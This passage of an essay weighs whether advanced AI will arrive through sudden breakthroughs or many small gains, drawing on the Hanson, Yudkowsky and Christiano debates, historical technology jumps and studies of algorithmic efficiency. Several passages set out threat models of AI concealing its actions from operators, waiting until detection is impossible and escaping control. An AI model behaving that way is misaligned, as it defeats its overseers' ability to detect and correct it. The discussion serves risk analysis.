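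The classification depends on how many people are working on a problem, not on how hard it is. A problem that many people work on can still go unsolved, as catastrophic forgetting has after more than thirty years of research. Genewein and colleagues treat better internal world models as part of the present paradigm's evolution, but they name explicit representations of world models as a possible paradigm shift. LeCun's programme could be either, depending on whether developers can attach it to a language model or have to start again.

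### What researchers think about scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a survey in its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics, and about a fifth were from companies.

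This is good evidence that scepticism about pure scaling was common among researchers, and Genewein and colleagues reported a similar consensus in 2026. But the respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical of the field. University researchers can't afford the largest training runs and build their careers on new ideas, which could incline them to think new ideas are needed. Researchers at the leading companies have the opposite bias, but they made up only a small part of the sample.

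The wording can also be read in different ways. Someone who expects developers to reach AGI within five years by adding a better memory to today's models could still answer "unlikely", because adding memory isn't just scaling. The survey question didn't cover how many breakthroughs were missing or how long they would take, and it concerned AGI, not superintelligence. The survey is also out of date, as METR's longest time horizon was about an hour when the report appeared.

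### Whether missing breakthroughs mean that danger is far off

People often find lists like these reassuring, reasoning that if AI still needs several breakthroughs, nobody has to worry for a long time. LeCun himself has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), though his reasons may be different.

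Hassabis accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion. In December 2025 he said that AGI was five to ten years away. In June 2026, in a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), he expected it around 2030, give or take a year, and warned that "we don't have long to prepare". In October he moved the date up to 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). The far end of his forecast had moved about six years closer in ten months, though he hadn't announced a solution to any problem on his list. At Stanford he said that several technologies he had thought were further off were coming together, especially agents, which can use tools and carry out a series of steps by themselves. 24matins also reports that he admits to using a more urgent tone so that governments and economists take the prospect seriously, so his public forecasts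 may overstate how much his private view has changed.

A sceptic can fairly ask how researchers could solve several problems in three years after failing to solve them for decades. Suppose five abilities are missing and the searches for them are independent. Each search would need an 87% chance of success within three years to give an even chance of finding all five. If each has a 70% chance, which is still optimistic, the chance of finding all five is only 17%. Forecasts like Hassabis's therefore depend on one idea solving several of the problems, or on existing methods solving most of them without a new idea. Both are possible. Better memory and continual learning could well have the same solution, and researchers struggled with language understanding for decades before largely solving it in a few years.

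AI could also become dangerous before it has everything on these lists, which describe what a machine needs to match people. A system could do great harm without matching people at everything. LeCun grants that language models excel at programming, which is also the skill needed to break into computers. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw could let a program with limited rights take over the computer it runs on.

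The lack of these abilities still offers some protection. An AI that can't run power stations or make chips depends on people who can, and one that can't plan for months would struggle to resist people trying to stop it. But this protection would end when somebody gave AI these abilities, and Russell argues that nobody can predict when that will happen.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the twelve years that followed

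Russell's favourite illustration comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and, less than a day after Rutherford gave it, thought of the nuclear chain reaction while walking in London. He realised that if a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, the process could feed itself.

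The story shows that an expert who sees no route to a technology may be proved wrong the next day, but not that experts usually are. People remember Rutherford's remark because of what happened next, and they forget the dismissals that proved correct. Experts have also been too optimistic about AI. Russell quotes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, who said in 1957 that machines would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future".

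Szilard's idea also didn't lead straight to a bomb. He imagined a chain reaction without knowing of any element that would sustain one. He patented the idea, had the British Admiralty keep the patent secret, and spent years looking for a suitable element. In December 1938 he gave up and told the Admiralty there was no longer any point in keeping the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons split uranium. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, almost twelve years after Rutherford's speech.

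Those years consist of two waits. In the first, which lasted a little over five years, physicists still needed a second discovery. The second lasted six and a half years, mostly because producing enough uranium and plutonium of the right kind required building enormous plants. If AI still needs several breakthroughs, it may well face a wait like the first, and progress could again look hopeless until the month of the discovery.

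The second wait fits AI much less well. Russell also quotes John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. McCarthy guessed it would take between five and 500 years. Developers have since started with the large engineering project instead, and they already have the data centres in which to try out a new idea. They would face a wait like the one in the 1940s only if the idea needed a new kind of hardware, such as chips that imitate nerve cells.

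Uranium fission was also public knowledge within weeks of its discovery, and physicists could see that it might lead to a bomb. Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939, but the United States didn't set up the Manhattan Project until 1942. An AI company that made the last breakthrough needed for superintelligence might not publish it, and governments might not have three years to respond.

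## The view that progress comes from many small improvements

Most technologies, including ships, cars and computers, became good through thousands of changes rather than one insight like Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Some people expect the same of AI. They accept that researchers sometimes have excellent ideas, but they think each idea adds only a little and rivals soon copy it. They expect AI to pass through many visible stages between being very useful and being impossible to control. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page on this disagreement, calls it a dispute about whether AI progress is "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few large pieces.

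### Hanson's case

Robin Hanson defended this view in the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky and has returned to it often since. He sees intelligence as just an average of how well something does many different mental tasks. In his view, a mind does well because it has many useful parts and a lot of knowledge, so getting one thing right can't improve it much. In a 2010 essay he compared minds to cities. New York is far more productive than a village, but nobody expects a planner to discover the theory of cities and use it to build a city that outdoes all the others. Cities improve bit by bit because their parts depend on one another in ways no planner fully understands.

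The rest of Hanson's case is economic. The collected debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues opens with his essay "Fund UberTool?", about an imaginary company looking for investors. The company has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another, and it plans to develop them in secret until it can take over much of the world economy. Hanson thought investors should be sceptical, because a company working in isolation has to make every improvement itself, while its rivals can also buy, copy or trade for everyone else's.

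His next essay gives a real example. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. Many of his ideas were eventually adopted widely, but his team never gained a large lead over the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools sped up only part of the work, since human brains still did the thinking at their usual speed. This reply is fair, and it limits what the example can show about AI, which would speed up the thinking too.

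Hanson's judgments about AI have held up less well than his general outlook. He thought machines learned slowly mainly because they lacked knowledge, so he admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Models that learn from raw text by one general method have long since overtaken Cyc. He was wrong about how machines would get their knowledge, but closer to right about how much they would need, since those models had to train on much of the internet.

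In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson suggested citations as a rough measure of lumpiness, meaning how much a field's progress depends on a few huge insights. If AI were lumpier than other fields, a few AI papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson said that they don't, and that citations are spread in much the same way in every field. This is some evidence that AI research progresses like other research. But in every field a few papers get most of the citations, and citation counts don't measure how much a machine's ability rose.

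Hanson's view still allows for fast change. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy that is run by computer copies of human brains and doubles in size about once a month. In his account, growth speeds up across the whole economy, and no single project takes it over.

### Christiano's case

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* bases its argument on two premises that don't depend on a theory of what intelligence consists of. The first is that a slightly worse version of anything is easier to build than the thing itself. The second is that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. Somebody should therefore build AI that could make the world economy grow by, say, 50% a year before anyone builds AI that could make it grow by 100% a year. Christiano expected years to pass between the two.

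Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the essay at length in September, and Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. He argued that if some AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month and would have got there first.

A small example with invented numbers shows what he had in mind. Suppose human researchers produce 100 units of AI progress a year, and AI's own contribution doubles every year:

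| Year | People | AI | Total | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 125 | |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 20% |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 67% |

AI overtakes people in the fourth year, after several years in which its share visibly rises. For a takeoff to last only weeks, AI's contribution would have to stay near zero until it was already doubling every few days, and Christiano saw no reason to expect that.

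He also made an economic argument. If a company can raise a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasoned, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. People tend to take large, inexpensive gains early. AlphaGo could beat the old trend because Go had been neglected until then, and he thought even that jump amounted to only a few years of progress. In a later conversation, Christiano, Ngo and colleagues discussed the Wright brothers, whose first aircraft needed a great deal of improvement before it was important. Christiano said he was increasingly confident that AI capable of transforming the world would be "a giant industry rather than an innovation."

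The argument depends on the premise that developers are already spending heavily on whatever turns out to matter. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

### Shulman's second miracle

In the 2021 discussions, Carl Shulman, who had also contributed to the 2008 debate, argued that a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would be extraordinary in itself. A sudden leap would also require what he called a "separate, additional miracle", in which someone finds a crucial algorithm with no weaker predecessors just as that loop is starting.

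Suppose, for illustration, that discoveries of that size occur at random about once every twenty years. The chance of one occurring in the year AI begins to speed up research would then be about 5%.

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, denied that there were two miracles. In his view general intelligence is one invention, and an AI that has it can do AI research for the same reason that it can do chemistry, so the leap starts the loop. Whether he or Shulman is right depends on whether AI can get good at AI research without that invention. If larger versions of ordinary models can do it, the leap and the loop have separate causes, and it would be a coincidence for them to happen together, as Shulman argued.

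Even then, the two events may not be independent. If AI makes research run ten times faster, a discovery that would come once in twenty years on average at the old speed has about a 39% chance of arriving in the next year. Shulman's argument therefore works better for the start of the loop than for the period when the loop is already running.

### The output test

To tell who was right, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten, which means it grows a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year.

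A "slow" takeoff would therefore still be the fastest economic change in history. If output doubled in four years and doubled again in the fifth, the economy would grow as much in five years as it would in fifty at today's rate. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay that examines Christiano's case, says the takeoff he describes is much faster than any in mainstream views. Christiano also described AI that doubles the speed of AI research, doubles it again six months later and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would total no more than a year.

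Models that assume no sudden discovery can also predict a fast takeoff. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. If training AGI would take about 10^31 operations with 2020 methods, the author gives a 40% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 70% chance that it lasts less than three. The author's best guess is that getting from AGI to superintelligence would also take less than a year, unless people choose to go more slowly.

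The test measures how quickly the economy takes up AI as well as how quickly AI improves, a defect that is easier to see now than in 2018. Suppose superintelligence arrived at the end of 2027, which the AI Futures Project considers possible, and doubled world output during 2028. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double between the start of 2024 and the end of 2027. At 3% a year, it will have grown by 9% by the end of 2026, so it would have to grow by another 83% in 2027. The takeoff would almost certainly count as fast, even if each model had been only slightly better than the one before.

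### How often other technologies have jumped

Christiano's premises are claims about how technology usually develops, so we can test them against history. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs, and measured each jump by how many years of ordinary progress it equaled. It found 88 jumps of ten years or more, but many were in trends so short or noisy that a jump meant little. Ten events clearly produced a jump of more than a century in at least one trend.

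*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes cases in which a technology jumped far ahead of its past trend. The atomic bomb brought the largest clear jump in the power of explosives. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, some 7,000 years ahead of the trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of its trend. Until then, the fastest ships had taken over a week.

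The odds the survey implies for AI depend on the question. A trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump of a century or more, so one looks very unlikely in any given decade. But 32% of the trends had at least one such jump, and on average these jumps supplied 14% of a trend's progress. The 14% figure is more relevant to whether a particular stretch of progress, such as the one from AGI to superintelligence, will come all at once. Grace had expected jumps to be rarer than the survey found.

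AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews about a dozen arguments for a jump in AI progress and finds none convincing. It finds no good reason to put the chance above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", but leaves the question open because many people who have thought about it disagree. When AI Impacts wrote this, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. The finished survey makes "extremely low" hard to defend, though it doesn't make a jump likely. The two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump as large as ten years. The chess trend was so smooth that a point four years ahead of it stands out on the graph.

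### Which cases and which measure

The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share of trends with jumps is more like an upper limit than an average for technology in general. This supports Christiano and Hanson's view. But the researchers followed some trends only briefly and may have missed jumps outside that period.

The choice of measure makes a larger difference. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well the product does its job. Sixteen of the trends were product features, and they contained 73 of the 88 jumps. Another six measured a product's performance, and they contained two jumps, neither of them large. Some of the most dramatic leaps did little for the purpose behind them:

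| Event | Jump in one feature | Effect on the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy for its weight: about 7,000 years | Not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same blast |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message: 2,085 years | Ships were still faster for messages over about 1,400 words |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size: about 400 years | Ran at a loss for years |
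| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached: 227 years | Could hit nothing smaller than a city |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed across the Atlantic: about 500 years | Cut Moscow to New York from 14 hours to 24 minutes |

AI Impacts gives an explanation much like Christiano's. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would pay up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such gun would be far better but also far more expensive. Value for money would therefore not jump, even if bullet speed did.

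This is a good reason to expect smooth progress in value for money, but loss of control doesn't depend on value for money. The cost of destroying a given area with explosives didn't change remarkably in August 1945, when one aircraft with one bomb destroyed a city. Likewise, if an AI can break out of its developer's computers, it matters very little that the ability was expensive.

AI Impacts' method can also miss large jumps in a fast-moving field, because it measures a jump by the years of ordinary progress it saves and counts only jumps of ten years or more. Ten years of ordinary progress changes AI far more than it changes bridges. METR's time horizon is 27 hours and growing about tenfold a year, so a breakthrough that saved three years would raise it at once to 27,000 hours, or more than thirteen working years. AI Impacts' method would treat that jump as too small to count. The smoothness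 of AI's past trends by this standard is therefore little reassurance that AI won't jump suddenly.

Grace's account of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, shows how short the "slightly worse version" stage can be. Theory seemed to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 physicists found a ceramic that worked at around that temperature, a surprising result but not far above the record. The next year a related ceramic worked above 90 degrees, 140 years ahead of the trend, and by 1988 the record was about 125. As Christiano would expect, a weaker version came first, and it provided about a year's warning.

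A jump may also mark the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden leap in AI would be a reason to expect the next advances sooner than usual.

### Smooth totals and abrupt events

Yudkowsky's main reply to Christiano is that a total can stay smooth while something inside it changes abruptly. He expected world output to keep to its usual path "up until the world ends abruptly". Output is the sum of millions of activities, and regulators, builders and customers limit how fast many of them change, whatever the technology can do. For example, he said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly change when people got vaccinated. He also imagined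 a company whose technology could drive a car perfectly well but ended the world a few years before the company's cars would have won approval.

By the end of the exchange, Christiano had come to think that Yudkowsky expected somebody to come from nowhere with an AI that could end the world, but not with one that made a fortune. This removed most of the economic predictions they might have bet on. It also means that steady growth in world output can't reassure anyone who takes Yudkowsky's scenario seriously, because such growth is part of that scenario.

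The survey of technologies contains clear examples of what he means. Aircraft became faster and flew further year by year, but this did not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until an aircraft could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919 one did, and the crossing suddenly became about four times faster, 351 years ahead of the trend. Someone who plotted the range of aircraft would have had a good deal of warning, but someone who plotted only the fastest crossing would have had none. Grace notes that somebody watching the speed of rockets could likewise have foreseen the leap to intercontinental missiles.

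Yudkowsky also denied that a precursor with nearly all the technology must have a large part of the impact. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. Amazon is a poor example, since in some markets the leader takes almost everything, however good the runner-up is. His example of an AI concealing its actions is better. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave and wait, because they would catch it, but one that can hide everything has no such reason. An AI's ability to hide its actions may rise smoothly from one level to the other, perhaps in hours, while its behaviour changes all at once.

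In his account, the operators might even welcome the previous stage. When an AI starts to avoid actions they would object to, they conclude that it has learned to be good.

This argument assumes that AIs judge their own abilities well. An AI that overestimates how much it can hide will act too soon, and people will catch it. With many systems of differing ability in use, at least one is likely to make that mistake. But these early failures would be a poor guide to later risk if even one system were patient enough to wait for a better moment to act.

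### Where the evidence applies

Bensinger thought the history of other technologies had almost no bearing on AI. In the conversation with Christiano and colleagues, he compared using it to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it might not stock a certain book because most shops don't sell books. He argued that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, in the form of people, so predictions about AI should be based on how intelligence works rather than on telescopes and steam engines.

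Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that if about one technology in twenty has a large effect as soon as it appears, the starting estimate for AI is 5%, which details can then raise or lower. He would raise it a lot for a bomb that used entirely new physics. He saw nothing comparable in AI, because he didn't think the human brain was a different kind of thing from the networks researchers already had.

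Shah's method seems sound, and the record since then supports him for the abilities that developers work hardest on. METR's time horizon has risen in fairly regular steps, and nobody has needed a new theory of the mind to explain it. For such abilities, it is reasonable to expect next year's models to be somewhat better versions of this year's.

The same evidence is a much weaker guide to abilities that nobody is trying to improve. Christiano argued, in comparing chimpanzees with humans, that qualities nobody selects for can change very quickly. Developers presumably aren't trying to make AI better at deceiving them or escaping from them. If those abilities arise as side effects of general skill, then by Christiano's reasoning they could jump. The finding that most jumps occur in features rather than in overall performance also supports this possibility.

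Yudkowsky's examples prove that thresholds exist, but he chose them knowing how they turned out, and they can't show that AI has a threshold just ahead. Christiano pressed him to say what he expected people to see beforehand, and complained that he couldn't claim credit for a theory's successes if it made no early predictions. Yudkowsky offered very little that would distinguish his view before the last few months.

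### How much warning weaker systems give

If this view is right, weaker AIs will cause trouble before stronger ones do. Some will try to deceive their operators and fail, or escape and be easy to shut down, and each failure will give people something to study and a reason to act. A long warning is more likely under this view than under any other view of what is missing. Hanson drew on this view in his 2017 essay *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* to argue that only the prospect of a sudden leap would justify much work on controlling AI so early, since otherwise people could deal with the problems with fewer resources once they saw them.

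How long the warning lasts depends on how steep the curve is. If an ability grows at a steady rate, the time between the first visible trouble and real danger is

doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ level at which trouble shows).

| Doubling time | Trouble shows at half the dangerous level | At a tenth | At a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
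| 1 month | 1 month | 3.3 months | 6.6 months |

The middle row uses the recent doubling time of METR's horizon. At that speed, people who follow Hanson's advice and wait to see the problems first would have between a few months and two years to solve them. If AI shortens the doubling time, the later stages will pass more quickly than the table shows.

People could also make the curve steeper by accident. Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research and then one day changed their minds, because all the intermediate stages would go by at once. A ban that limited the use of AI while its abilities kept growing could have that effect.

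Visible trouble might not produce a response, either. Christiano wrote that by the time extremely powerful AI appears, "probably everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves and alarmed people, yet regulators still moved slowly and rich countries stopped building vaccine factories once they had enough for themselves. He also said that a smaller attack before those of 11 September 2001 wouldn't have surprised him, but that the world would have reacted to it far less. A bomb at the World Trade Center had in fact killed six people in 1993.

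Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed what might settle their dispute before it was too late. Yudkowsky could imagine Christiano declaring him right six months before the end, but saw only a tiny benefit in that. Christiano answered that he cared a lot about those six months. Yudkowsky wasn't sure how he would use them and doubted that other people would notice what was happening.

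## What the history of AI algorithms shows about large and small advances

AI's history offers more direct evidence than the history of telegraphs and steamships. Researchers have published many changes to how language models learn, and anyone with enough computers can rebuild the old versions and compare them. Two groups have tried to measure how much those changes helped, and their results seem to support opposite views.

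### Half the computing power every eight months

Ho and colleagues collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, each tested on how well it predicted text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper English. They fitted an equation in which errors fall as models and datasets grow, and each parameter and each word of training text counts for more in later years. They used that yearly increase to measure progress in algorithms.

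Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. Their 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, so algorithms could have become anywhere from 1.5 to 64 times more efficient each year. If the central estimate held from 2014 to 2023, the total gain would be about 22,000 times, although no comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000 times. Developers also used about a million times more computing power over those years. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and the rest to algorithms.

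Sources give three figures for the transformer's contribution. The compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 given earlier comes from the paper's first version, of March 2024, but the version in the NeurIPS proceedings gives 9.6, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of about 60 to the same paper, but neither version gives that as its own estimate. The figure probably comes from a 61-fold saving, quoted in both versions, that Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 when they compared a transformer with an older translation system.

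Efficiency gains multiply, so calculating the share of the total that comes from one such gain requires logarithms. For example, a change that doubles efficiency and another that triples it produce a sixfold gain, and logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of 9.6 is 0.98 and that of the total gain is about 4.3, so the transformer's share is 23%. With the earlier figure of 7.2, it is 20%.

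More than three-quarters of the gains are then left for other changes, which fits the view that small improvements account for most of the progress. But the equation doesn't show which ideas were responsible, because it counts any improvement that comes with the passing years as algorithmic progress.

The paper also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, its first author, has since called this assumption clearly false in an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI. He accepts that, if the critic Parker Whitfill is right, progress might have been as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated.

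### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues tested individual ideas with experiments called ablations. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part with an older version, retrained it, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same error.

Most of the changes made little difference. Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments made during training changed efficiency by less than 5%. A newer formula inside the network's units improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each word's position in the text improved it by a factor of 1.44. The largest of these gains, a factor of 1.87, came from moving normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a manageable range, to an earlier point in each layer.

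Gundlach and colleagues then put back four old parts at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the loss would have been a factor of 3.55, but it was only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than a Model T because its parts don't suit one another. Multiplying gains measured one at a time will therefore tend to overstate the combined effect of small advances.

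The whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer likewise gained only 7.9, where multiplication predicted 21.7. The paper adds rough estimates from other research:

- 3 for better training data
- 2 for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text
- 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens

Multiplied together, all this makes a gain of about 76. The 22,000 of Ho and colleagues is some 290 times larger.

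### An advantage that grows with scale

Most of the missing gain appears only in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and found that the errors followed curves of the form

error above the minimum = A ÷ C^a,

where C is computing power, A is a constant and a sets how quickly errors fall. The minimum is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The value of a was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

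That small difference has a large effect over a wide range of C. If the transformer gets ten times as much computing power, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about 24 times as much, to match it. The transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in computing power. This growth is how Gundlach and colleagues arrive at 352 for the switch to early transformers at 2023 budgets.

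The other change whose value grew with scale was a better balance between model size and training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional computing power on size. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the computing power would build a model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that size and text should grow at similar rates. The correction hardly mattered for small training runs, but by 2023 it was worth a factor of 3.7.

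| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The changes in the top two rows account for 88% of the total, which supports the view that a few large advances produced most of the progress. But the total leaves out better training data and tokens. Including the paper's rough estimates for those, 3 and 1.6, lowers the share of the two large changes to about 74%.

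The extrapolation is a bigger weakness. The transformers in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, while GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Gundlach and colleagues had to extend the LSTM's curve across about five more tenfold increases in computing power to reach the budgets of 2023. If the gap between the two curves' slopes were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curve still matched the measured results at one point. An earlier version of the paper gave a total gain of 6,930, about twice the current figure.

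The share of the gain that came from the two large changes is more certain than the size of the total gain. The two changes accounted for most of the gain in every sensitivity test, and for close to 90% in the earlier version. Still, researchers have had little reason to find out how best to train a large LSTM, and better settings might narrow the gap.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found a similar pattern in somewhat larger models, with about 165 million parameters. Three changes that help at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. Josephson estimates from other research that the transformer's gain is 10 to 50 times in large models.

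### How one switch can look like yearly progress

A single invention can look like a steady stream of them if its advantage grows with scale. Suppose developers replace an old design in the second year with one that is ten times more efficient, and then invent nothing else. Suppose also that they use four times as much computing power each year, about the pace Ho and colleagues cite for these years, and that the new design's advantage grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in computing power, as the transformer's did. The advantage would then keep growing every year without another invention.

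| Year | Computing power used | Gain over the old design | Gain over last year's method at equal computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 17 | none |
| 4 | 64 | 29 | none |
| 5 | 256 | 50 | none |
| 6 | 1,024 | 86 | none |

Algorithms seem to improve by 71% a year from the second year to the sixth when measured against the old design, although nobody has had a new idea in that time. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern with realistic figures. Progress across one series of transformers was about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and zero when measured against ordinary transformers.

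This illusion may not explain the eight-month halving time. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that Ho and colleagues' data include models of different sizes from the same years, so the equation should in principle show no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same computing power. In practice, later models usually had more computing power, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Ho thinks the growing advantage explains much of the measured progress, but he is wary of relying on one set of small experiments.

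*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, shows how much of the estimated efficiency gain depends on larger computers. Using the earlier version of the figures, it compares a total 21,400-fold gain by 2025 with the 155-fold gain the same ideas would have produced if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. At that fixed scale, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from one change, the transformer.

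### What is left for small improvements

Byrnes, who expects one missing idea to lead to superintelligence, read this evidence as support for that view. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) guesses that improvements to the basic learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, have multiplied efficiency by less than ten, or about 30% a year. He says he is no expert on training language models, and he raised this guess from three-to-fivefold after comments from others.

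His most concrete check is nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a model as good as GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat does it for $73, a 600-fold saving in seven years, which Byrnes tentatively divides as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
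| Software better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

The factors multiply to 600, so on a logarithmic scale better learning methods account for only a quarter of the saving. Byrnes didn't test the individual figures, and other ways of dividing up the total would fit just as well.

He also thinks some estimates count the same progress twice. When a company buys more chips, the chips spend more time waiting for one another, and engineers work to restore the lost speed. This work lets the company use its new chips properly but doesn't reduce the computing a model needs. Published figures partly support him. Large training runs used 30% of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019, 46% in 2022 and about 40% in 2024.

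Those figures come from a critic. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes that a commenter wrote largely with AI, argues that Gundlach and colleagues tested six of the field's more than forty innovations. One of the others, a method of adjusting parameters called Muon, may double efficiency by itself. Someone who had worked on the Gundlach paper answered that many of these innovations came after mid-2023, when both studies' data end. That defends the paper but also means it can't show whether small advances have become more important since then.

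Many small advances could together have a very large effect. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that leading companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. Forty 1.2-fold improvements would multiply to nearly 1,500-fold. But if they overlapped as much as the parts in the ablation experiments did, the total would be only about 5-fold based on the comparison of four parts, or about 130-fold based on the comparison with the LSTM. Outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer, because companies keep most of their recent methods secret.

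Larger computers can't explain all the progress. Ho points out that gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on a broad exam called MMLU, although training it took about the same computing power. From this he calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computing power that any model has needed to reach a given level, and its headline estimate is a 60-fold fall each year. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50.

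Ho and Byrnes attribute much of this to better data. A developer can have a large model write training examples for a small one, a technique called distillation. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the computing power. Distillation reduces the computing power needed for existing abilities, but it is less clear how much it improves the best models, which have no stronger model to learn from. Companies also spend billions of dollars a year paying experts to write examples and build practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

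A few large ideas seem to have shaped how models learn, but their training data improved through thousands of small contributions. Progress in data therefore looks much more like Hanson's many small pieces than like a breakthrough. Ho and colleagues couldn't separate this progress from progress in algorithms, and Gundlach and colleagues didn't test it, so both papers may have missed the largest source of small improvements.

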